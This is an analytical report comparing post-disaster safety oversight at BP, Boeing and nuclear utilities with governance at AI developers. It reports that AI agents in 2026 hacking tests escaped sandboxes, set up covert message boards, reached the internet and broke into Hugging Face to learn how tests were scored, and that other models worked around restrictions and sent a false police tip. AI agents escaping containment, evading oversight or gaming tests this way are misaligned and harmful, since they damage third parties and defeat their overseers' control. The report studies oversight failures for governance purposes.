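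Nobody has shown such a chain for Boeing's cuts in 2026. In September the company discouraged managers from filling non-critical jobs and limited travel. *Boeing tightens its belt as crucial SPEEA contract vote looms* (Johnsson, 2026) linked these limits to a possible strike by the engineers' union. On 9 November Boeing announced it would cut about 2,500 jobs, or about 5 percent of its commercial airplane workforce (Hürriyet Daily News, *Boeing to cut 5 pct of commercial airplane workforce*, 2026). The union said Boeing would not rule out deeper cuts (Australian Aviation, *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe*, 2026).

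The reason for the job cuts is partly reassuring, because a safety committee should want Boeing to delay a production increase if the factory is not ready. Stephanie Pope, who runs the commercial business, said factories and suppliers needed more time to stabilise before production could rise, which left Boeing with too many staff. The company now expects 737 MAX production to reach 47 aircraft a month in early 2027, according to CNA's *Boeing leaves open possibility of more layoffs amid stalled production plans* (2026).

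The layoffs could endanger safety later, if Boeing loses experienced people and then has to hire quickly. The same thing happened after the pandemic, and Boeing did not formally assess how an inexperienced workforce would affect safety. It could publish such an assessment before the layoffs take effect, showing how many experienced mechanics and inspectors will remain on each line.

### Turnover

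People who lived through a disaster know why an inconvenient rule exists, but their successors may not. That may help explain why engineers at BP's Toledo refinery left out an automatic shut-off in 2016.

BP has recently replaced most of the senior people who could defend its reforms. Its chief executive left in December 2025, and Meg O'Neill took over in April 2026 after an interim appointment. BP's *Directorate Change* (2026), published in March, named Satish Pai as the new head of the board's safety committee and announced that three other directors would leave. The company also changed its chair in 2026. The newcomers may care just as much about safety, but BP now depends more on its written rules, and on less senior staff remembering why those rules exist.

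Turnover can also improve oversight, as it did on Boeing's board safety committee, whose current members know far more about aviation than the first ones did. The effect of turnover depends on whether the new people learn about past accidents.

Manufacturers can lose production knowledge quickly. C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined the labour hours Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner and estimated that the company lost almost 40 percent of its accumulated production experience each year. At that rate, less than a quarter would remain after three years without new production. Benkard measured labour productivity, so his figure cannot be applied directly to safety, but it suggests why an aircraft maker should be careful about laying people off and rehiring later.

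### Whether companies remember disasters

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that years without an accident can lead to complacency: "People can forget to be afraid." Research on organisations only partly supports this warning.

Peter Madsen studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009). He found that mining organisations learned from both their own disasters and those at other mines how to prevent future ones.

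*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Madsen and Vinit Desai, compared how past successes and failures affected later launches by organisations that send rockets into orbit. The organisations learned more from failures, and those lessons faded more slowly than what they learned from successes.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, found that drug companies focused on safety after a serious error. Over time their attention drifted back to other goals, such as innovation, until another serious error returned it to safety.

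These findings conflict less than they seem to. Madsen and Desai showed that lessons from failure fade more slowly than lessons from success, so they can still fade. The studies also measured different things, and a company can retain a lesson but stop giving it priority. BP still had guidance on overfilled vessels when Toledo's drum overflowed, but that guidance had not changed the unit's design.

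Failures are also more obvious in rocketry, where the next launch soon tests whether engineers have fixed the problem. A refinery can run for years with a missing safeguard and no failure to remind staff of the risk. Refineries and nuclear plants are therefore probably more prone to drift than the rocket study suggests, although none of the three studies tested this directly.

### How long the arrangements lasted

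The table compares the main arrangements at BP, Boeing, TEPCO and the American nuclear utilities. "Power to stop" means the power to halt an operation or keep it shut down, rather than to persuade someone else to do so.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Reports to | Power to stop | Fixed end date | Who can end it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP board safety committee | Predates Texas City, strengthened afterwards | Full board | No | No | Board | Active, with a new chair |
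| BP's independent expert, Duane Wilson | Texas City | Board safety committee | No | Minimum of five years | Board | Minimum term ended in 2012 |
| BP Safety and Operational Risk | Deepwater Horizon | Chief executive | Could intervene | No | Chief executive | Current powers unclear |
| BP process safety monitor | Criminal plea over Deepwater Horizon | BP and US government | No | Four years | Court | Expired |
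| Boeing board safety committee | 737 MAX crashes | Full board | No | No | Board, within the shareholder settlement | Active, 16 meetings in 2025 |
| Boeing ombudsperson | Shareholder settlement | Chief aerospace safety officer | No | Five years from 2022 | Boeing, after the term | Commitment could end in 2027 |
| FAA limits on Boeing | 737 MAX crashes and door plug | FAA | Yes | No | FAA | Mostly eased |
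| Offsite review committees | Nuclear licence conditions | Utility executives | No | No | Utility, sometimes with NRC approval | Still used, in varying forms |
| INPO | Three Mile Island | Utility chief executives | No | No | Member utilities | Active |
| Millstone overseers | Retaliation against employees | NRC and company | No, but the NRC kept reactors shut | No | NRC | Order ended in 1999 |
| TEPCO monitoring committee | Fukushima | TEPCO's board | No | No | TEPCO's board | Disbanded in September |
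| Japanese ban on moving fuel | Security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Nuclear Regulation Authority | Yes | No | Nuclear Regulation Authority | Ended in 2023 |

The last column is a poor measure of safety, since a reform can survive on paper after it stops changing anyone's behaviour, and it can also end because it succeeded. The column does show who had to agree before a company could drop a reform.

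### Outside pressure

One plausible explanation for the differences is that reforms last when an outsider with power over operations keeps demanding them. Millstone's owner had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart its reactors, and complaints from employees fell. Once TEPCO could not load fuel, it began repairing detectors within a day. A utility cannot on its own drop an offsite committee that its nuclear licence requires, so the industry's 2016 plan to shrink these committees began by removing the requirement from licences.

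Safety problems have sometimes persisted even when a regulator had the power to act. Security gates at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa kept malfunctioning through two and a half years of extra inspections, even though the regulator was keeping the reactors shut. The FAA had power over Boeing's factories for the whole decade in which workers failed to record removed parts, and it accepted one inadequate fix after another. The NRC could have closed Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid. A regulator's power does little good if the regulator misses the problem or accepts the company's explanation.

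Some reforms lasted with little pressure of this kind. Boeing's board safety committee was meeting regularly before the door plug accident brought tighter FAA limits. At BP, Tier 1 and Tier 2 events fell from 72 in 2018 to 27 in 2025, after its monitors' terms and its agreement with the EPA had expired. Changes in which businesses BP counted may explain some of this fall, but there is no sign that releases surged when the monitors left. INPO has lasted 47 years without legal power of its own, although utilities know that the NRC can act if INPO fails.

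Pressure may also make learning shallower. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), by Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee, found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls in the United States than from government-required ones, judging by how many required recalls they had later. A company under orders may fix the part the regulator named without changing the process that produced it. TEPCO similarly repaired its detectors quickly but kept patching up its gates.

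The cases suggest that an outsider who can halt operations gets quick action on whatever they check. Other improvements depend more on the company's own managers and directors. A dozen arrangements, most of them created after disasters, can't settle the broader question. Regulators also watch the worst companies longest, which makes outside pressure look less effective than it is.

Boeing's reforms face a test in 2027, when its safety management system becomes mandatory and its commitment to the ombudsperson could expire. Boeing also plans to build more aircraft, and its bonus formula gives financial results four times the weight of safety and execution combined.

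## Safety committees and outside reviewers at AI developers

OpenAI has a board committee that can halt the release of an AI model. The safety committees on BP's and Boeing's boards have no comparable power over a refinery or an aircraft. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during an internal test. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking.

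### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI's board made the Safety and Security Committee responsible for overseeing model development and release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

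In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's position:

- It belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
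- It can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

When OpenAI's company directors decide safety and security matters, they must disregard shareholders' returns and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

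OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, whereas TEPCO's board needed no one's consent to disband its monitoring committee. However, OpenAI's nonprofit can change the authority of OpenAI's safety committee if it gives the attorney general advance notice.

The nonprofit's directors are not very independent of the company. In early September 2026, all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticised the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two nonprofit-only directors, including Kolter, within a year (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI had not named the second with less than two months left before the deadline.

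The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Boeing's filings contain no evidence this direct that a board committee affected decisions. However, OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

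The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had staff of its own. Without staff, members depend on managers to tell them what is happening in research, as BP's directors did before Texas City.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives outsiders power over who sits on its board. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that the trust holds special shares, which let it elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees also get notice of some major corporate decisions. They cannot stop a release themselves, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without their consent.

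Anthropic makes decisions about particular models below board level, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for further training or release. The officer reported serious breaches of the policy to the board, which approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the responsible scaling officer. He understood the models well but, like Bob Fryar at BP, he was checking work he had helped to lead.

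Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have published less about who can overrule whom. Google DeepMind has described two councils, led by its own senior staff, that review projects and recommend safety measures. The frameworks that Microsoft and Meta published in 2025 left release decisions to senior managers. All of these arrangements are internal, so management can presumably change them.

| Body | Reports to | Can see | Can stop | Who can end it |
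|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit board | Management briefings; the chair also sees company board papers | Releases; its power over internal tests is unclear | Nonprofit board can change its powers after notice to California |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody above the trustees | Notice of some major decisions | Nothing directly; it can replace directors | A large majority of shareholders |
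| Anthropic's board | The trust and shareholders, who elect it | Management's reports, including serious breaches of the scaling policy | Anything, by instructing the chief executive | The trust and shareholders can replace its members |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (2025 policy) | Chief executive and board | Tests of models and safeguards | Training and releases, jointly with the chief executive | Board, by changing the policy |
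| METR, as OpenAI's outside reviewer | OpenAI and the public | What OpenAI agrees to share | Nothing | OpenAI |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. It left off many of its products' safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

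OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how that isolation failed. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a software installation service that the sandboxes could reach. Agents turned the service into a message board and, two weeks later, used it to get onto the internet.

#### The missed warnings

An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. Security staff rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests. The people leading the response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. By 8 July, agents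 had set up a new message board and regained internet access.

Agents then searched Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, for solutions to their test. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until 20 July, a day after its own security alarm went off, and announced it on 21 July.

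OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning as they work and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the version in use by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

#### What the committee did

The Safety and Security Committee's clearest power is over releases, but the main model in the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would not have come to the committee for a release decision. The California agreement says the committee also oversees development, so it may have been able to stop the tests. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

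It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings of May and June. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the committee was overseeing the company's review and getting regular briefings on new controls. But OpenAI's August account of its changes doesn't mention the committee, so there is no public evidence that the committee ordered any of them.

#### The outside investigation

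OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behavior. They published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

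This investigation covered the models' behaviour, not the managers' decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on what the models did may end up making the company's defence for it. The objection is a good one, because the reviewers could be right about what every agent did and still not explain why OpenAI restarted the tests in July.

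About five weeks after the report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact at the company, and another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

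OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged misconduct, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell a reviewer. Later in October, METR published another invited review, this one of how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said the work had caused significant costs and delays, so the pause is good evidence that the company changed its conduct.

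The company also now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and tests that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, work stops by default, as it does under Boeing's "move ready" rule. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

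OpenAI reorganised some of its safety staff around the time of the break-in. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A year earlier, the state's attorney general had accepted the committee's powers as part of the restructuring deal.

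### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and it had disclosed four such cases by 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved recklessly by dismissing evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

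In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Most often, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

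That was a broad response to incidents that had done little damage. Neither Anthropic's board nor its trust is publicly known to have acted before or after them. The trust's main power is to choose directors, which is too slow and indirect to catch a badly configured test.

### What the law requires

No federal law requires an American AI developer to have a board safety committee or an outside auditor. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to have board committees on safety and security.

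The main American law on the subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to hire any.

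Each developer writes its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group accused OpenAI of violating even that requirement when it released a coding model in February. Penalties can reach millions of dollars.

A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. OpenAI has had a detailed Preparedness Framework for years, but in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls the new document weaker. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The newer framework also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases,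 although the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI models calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system under which the government can review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch. According to Fortune (2026), the administration said in August that it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not disclose its contents.

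In December the White House announced deadlines for another voluntary agreement, this one with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its technical controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit is unfinished.

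### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives outlined in November, would replace much of this voluntary system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants.

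A review before public release would have missed the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Testing before internal use would cover such prototypes. But the break-in began during training and testing, so the evaluators would also need to monitor those stages or make sure their own tests could not go wrong in the same way.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes proposed legislation that would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and let the commerce secretary block an unacceptably dangerous release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. States could still adopt stronger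 protections.

Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require government approval before an advanced model is released, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than the version of FRONTIER then under discussion.

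None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act would allow the commerce secretary to issue emergency orders halting dangerous models almost as soon as it was enacted, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

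## Which arrangements would work at AI developers

The case for copying arrangements from BP, Boeing and the nuclear industry at AI companies can be set out in four steps:

1. AI developers face the same conflict between schedule and safety.
2. Their warnings pass through the same kind of chain, from the people who notice a danger to the people who can stop the work.
3. Reforms improved that chain in other industries.
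4. Similar reforms would therefore help AI developers.

### Testing the argument

OpenAI faces the conflict described in the first step, since safety work after the Hugging Face break-in delayed research. No public evidence shows that a deadline led OpenAI to restart its hacking tests on 7 July, so the break-in itself doesn't demonstrate this conflict. Many people at AI companies worry about catastrophe far more than refinery managers did, but that may not be enough protection, since TEPCO's senior nuclear executives also considered safety their top priority before Fukushima.

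OpenAI's handling of warnings also looks similar to BP's. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff learned of the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the next alert eight days later did not know about it. OpenAI lost this finding within its own incident response in about a week, while at BP it might have taken a year of merging reports for such a finding to disappear.

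That speed is a good reason to doubt that older reforms would work unchanged. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers 14 days after the June alert, so a committee that met quarterly could easily have missed the whole episode. However, AI developers have better records, because agents write out much of their reasoning and software can search it quickly.

The third step is the weakest. Boeing's directors heard far more about safety in 2023 than in 2018, but a door plug still came off one of its planes. BP's releases fell, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to its central safety function and how much to selling refineries. Reforms often got more information to senior leaders, but there is less evidence that they changed decisions. An AI company might still reasonably try them, since a committee or an outside expert costs little compared with training a model. The main risk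 is that a weak committee reassures people who would otherwise demand something stronger.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how similar the industries are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes work on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" about building on proven methods. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. Critics have pointed out that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are under central control and have clear physical limits. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that it compares AI with civilian power stations. This only partly answers the critics, because a power station also has physical limits, since it stays in one place and its engineers know what would cause a meltdown.

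### Where AI differs

AI developers are still discovering what their models will do, whereas refinery engineers know what happens when a tower overflows. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to illegitimate methods to solve hard tasks. An auditor who checks whether staff followed the rules will not find a danger that the rules leave out. Some researchers want developers to demonstrate that certain risks are below set thresholds, as in nuclear regulation. This rightly puts the burden of proof on developers, but nobody can reliably calculate the probability of behaviour that researchers have only just noticed. Reviewers therefore need to run their own experiments on the models.

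AI also has no agreed equivalent of the oil industry's process safety event. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and by what it did to hide it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for models and the safeguards for each level, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. A company would need both METR's scale, to grade what agents have done, and the hazard levels, to classify what a model could do.

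When BP installed better leak detectors, its leak count rose, and nobody could go back and find the leaks the old ones had missed. AI developers can avoid this problem by running their newest monitor on stored records of old training runs. OpenAI did this after the break-in and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If developers published such rates, using the same monitor for old and new models, they would have a useful leading indicator.

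AI products also change much faster. Boeing expected to extend a safety management system to the 737 line ten years after first promising one, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times in one year. An annual review could assess a model that few people still use. Events such as the start of a large training run or an agent's escape from its sandbox should trigger reviews instead.

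Some of the danger comes from models that the public never uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident reporting rules may not cover the internal prototype that did most of the hacking. Oversight should begin before release, just as reactor inspections begin before a plant sells electricity.

In most places, an AI developer also has no licence that a regulator could withdraw. A blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let the government go to court to halt a model's development or its internal or public use. A judge would protect companies from a mistaken shutdown, but courts can be slow. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in. An emergency order that a court reviewed within days would suit a fast-moving danger better.

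Finally, BP, Boeing and TEPCO all survived their disasters and could learn from them. OpenAI says current models make it possible for people to lose control of an AI system, and the worst such accident might be impossible to reverse. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but if it is possible, developers have to learn as much as they can from near misses. BP's Toledo refinery fixed the wrong problem after a near miss in 2019, so serious near misses at AI companies deserve the kind of outside investigation that other industries reserve for disasters.

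### What each arrangement would need

#### A board committee

A committee at an AI developer would need clear authority over training and internal tests as well as releases. It would also need its own staff and some information that managers do not select. For example, its staff could get an automatic notice whenever an agent left its sandbox. Members could not review every experiment, so they would need to decide in advance which events required their attention.

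OpenAI's technical report says that the company's safety governance processes, which include the board committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group, covered the response to the break-in. The report doesn't include what either group asked for. A committee could publish its decisions a few months after making them, which would protect trade secrets and still let outsiders judge its work.

#### An independent expert with a fixed term

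According to METR, three people carried out the outside inquiry into the break-in, working at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", like those who examine plane crashes.

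METR has since said that such investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

An expert should have this access before an accident. A three-year term that the company could neither shorten nor renew would remove the expert's temptation to please it. Nguyen and colleagues fear that inquiries into model behaviour will neglect managers' decisions, so the expert should also examine those. Employees who talked to the expert would need protection, especially after OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact.

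Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who could do some of this work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the promise as part of a self-regulatory approach. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from an accreditation rule, but the question is fair because a developer that can choose any auditor may choose a lenient one.

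#### A central function with stop authority

This department would need authority over training and internal tests and a head who reported to the chief executive and could go directly to the board. It would also need experts in both computer security and model behaviour, so that someone would recognise what a message board among agents meant.

People with the authority to stop work also need a working way to do it. After the break-in, OpenAI began building tools to find and halt tests across the company, and a system to end a test if on-call staff did not respond to an alert. The person who approves restarting a test should not have a project that depends on its results.

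Too many alarms could make the department ineffective, as happened in the control room at BP's Toledo refinery before the fatal fire. A developer could limit automatic stops to a few clear events, such as an agent reaching the internet during a test meant to be offline, and let staff decide how to respond to other alerts.

#### A peer inspection body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, rather than on INPO.

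李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest description of the body's planned work. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Accreditation would partly answer Desai's question, although the audited companies would then run the body that approves their auditors.

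Government authority backs both FINRA and INPO. An article in Lawfare argues for an AI body whose binding rules the government could approve or change, as it can with FINRA's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls nuclear self-regulation "unusually effective", but cites the argument that it depends on a constant threat of stricter regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* gives the key role of industry groups in improving aviation and nuclear safety as a reason for hope about AI consortia, but those industries also had regulators that could ground an aircraft or close a reactor.

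Getting everyone to join would be difficult. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and some people feared that the body would shut competitors out. INPO now has a similar problem. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining.

AI companies also compete more directly than most nuclear utilities did, so they have more reason to keep a rival's engineers out. The inspection body could employ permanent inspectors instead, bar them from joining a developer for a year after leaving, and have them examine sandboxes and monitoring rather than training methods. To put pressure on companies with poor ratings, it could discuss the ratings in front of all the chief executives, as INPO does, but also publish them.

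#### An imposed monitor

A monitor would need a legal order, engineers who understood the models, and a penalty that affected the company's work. The Millstone order is the best precedent, because the reactors stayed shut until the regulator was satisfied. A similar order could pause a certain type of AI training or testing on the same condition. California's lawsuit could lead to a monitor if the two sides settled on those terms.

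A government monitor would also need protection from politicians. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) said in November that staff at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. Another Lawfare article argues that without truly independent agencies, an AI supervisor will follow the party in power wherever it sits in government. The company and the White House would find it harder to influence a monitor who reported to a court and published the findings.

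### The July break-in as a test case

The following is reasoning rather than evidence, because nobody can rerun the events of July 2026. The warning signs also look clearer in hindsight. This reasoning assumes that OpenAI had each arrangement in the form described above, apart from the weaknesses listed in the last column.

The main chances to intervene were the first sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June, and the two days before the tests resumed on 7 July. On 5 July, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the software installation service.

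| Arrangement | When it might have caught the problem | What it would have needed to know | Where it would probably have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | 5 to 7 July, by delaying the restart | That the events of May, June and July were connected | Managers had not made the connection themselves |
| Independent expert | June, by reading the agents' transcripts | Which training runs to examine, with full access to them | The expert might have been studying a model due for release |
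| Central function | 27 June, by stopping the test | What on-call staff had found, and the sighting in May | It might have accepted a software repair as the solution |
| Peer inspection body | Before May, by inspecting the sandboxes | What the sandboxes could reach, and which tests had no monitoring | Inspectors from other developers might have considered the set-up normal |
| Imposed monitor | 5 to 7 July, if a restart needed outside approval | A prompt and complete incident report | No authority had a reason to impose one before the break-in |

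The central function would have had the best chance. It could have acted on 27 June without waiting for a meeting, and the on-call staff already knew about the message board. Stopping the test that day would have given OpenAI time to find out what the agents were doing, though it would not have removed their tendency to cheat. The peer inspectors could have helped earliest, by asking why a sandbox with no internet access could reach a service that had it. But the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, so inspectors might have judged it safe.

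The committee, the central function and the monitor all share a weakness, because each depends on staff to pass on what they have found. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance of catching the problem. If their chances were independent, at least one of them would catch it 78 percent of the time:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

But suppose staff pass on the finding only half the time, and each group then has an 80 percent chance of acting on it. Each group's own chance is still 40 percent, but their combined chance is much lower:

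0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 0.50

A fourth group that relied on the same staff would raise the chance of noticing the problem by less than half a percentage point. An expert who read the transcripts, and had an independent 40 percent chance of noticing it, would raise the total to about 70 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a developer with several layers of oversight should let at least one of them search the original records.
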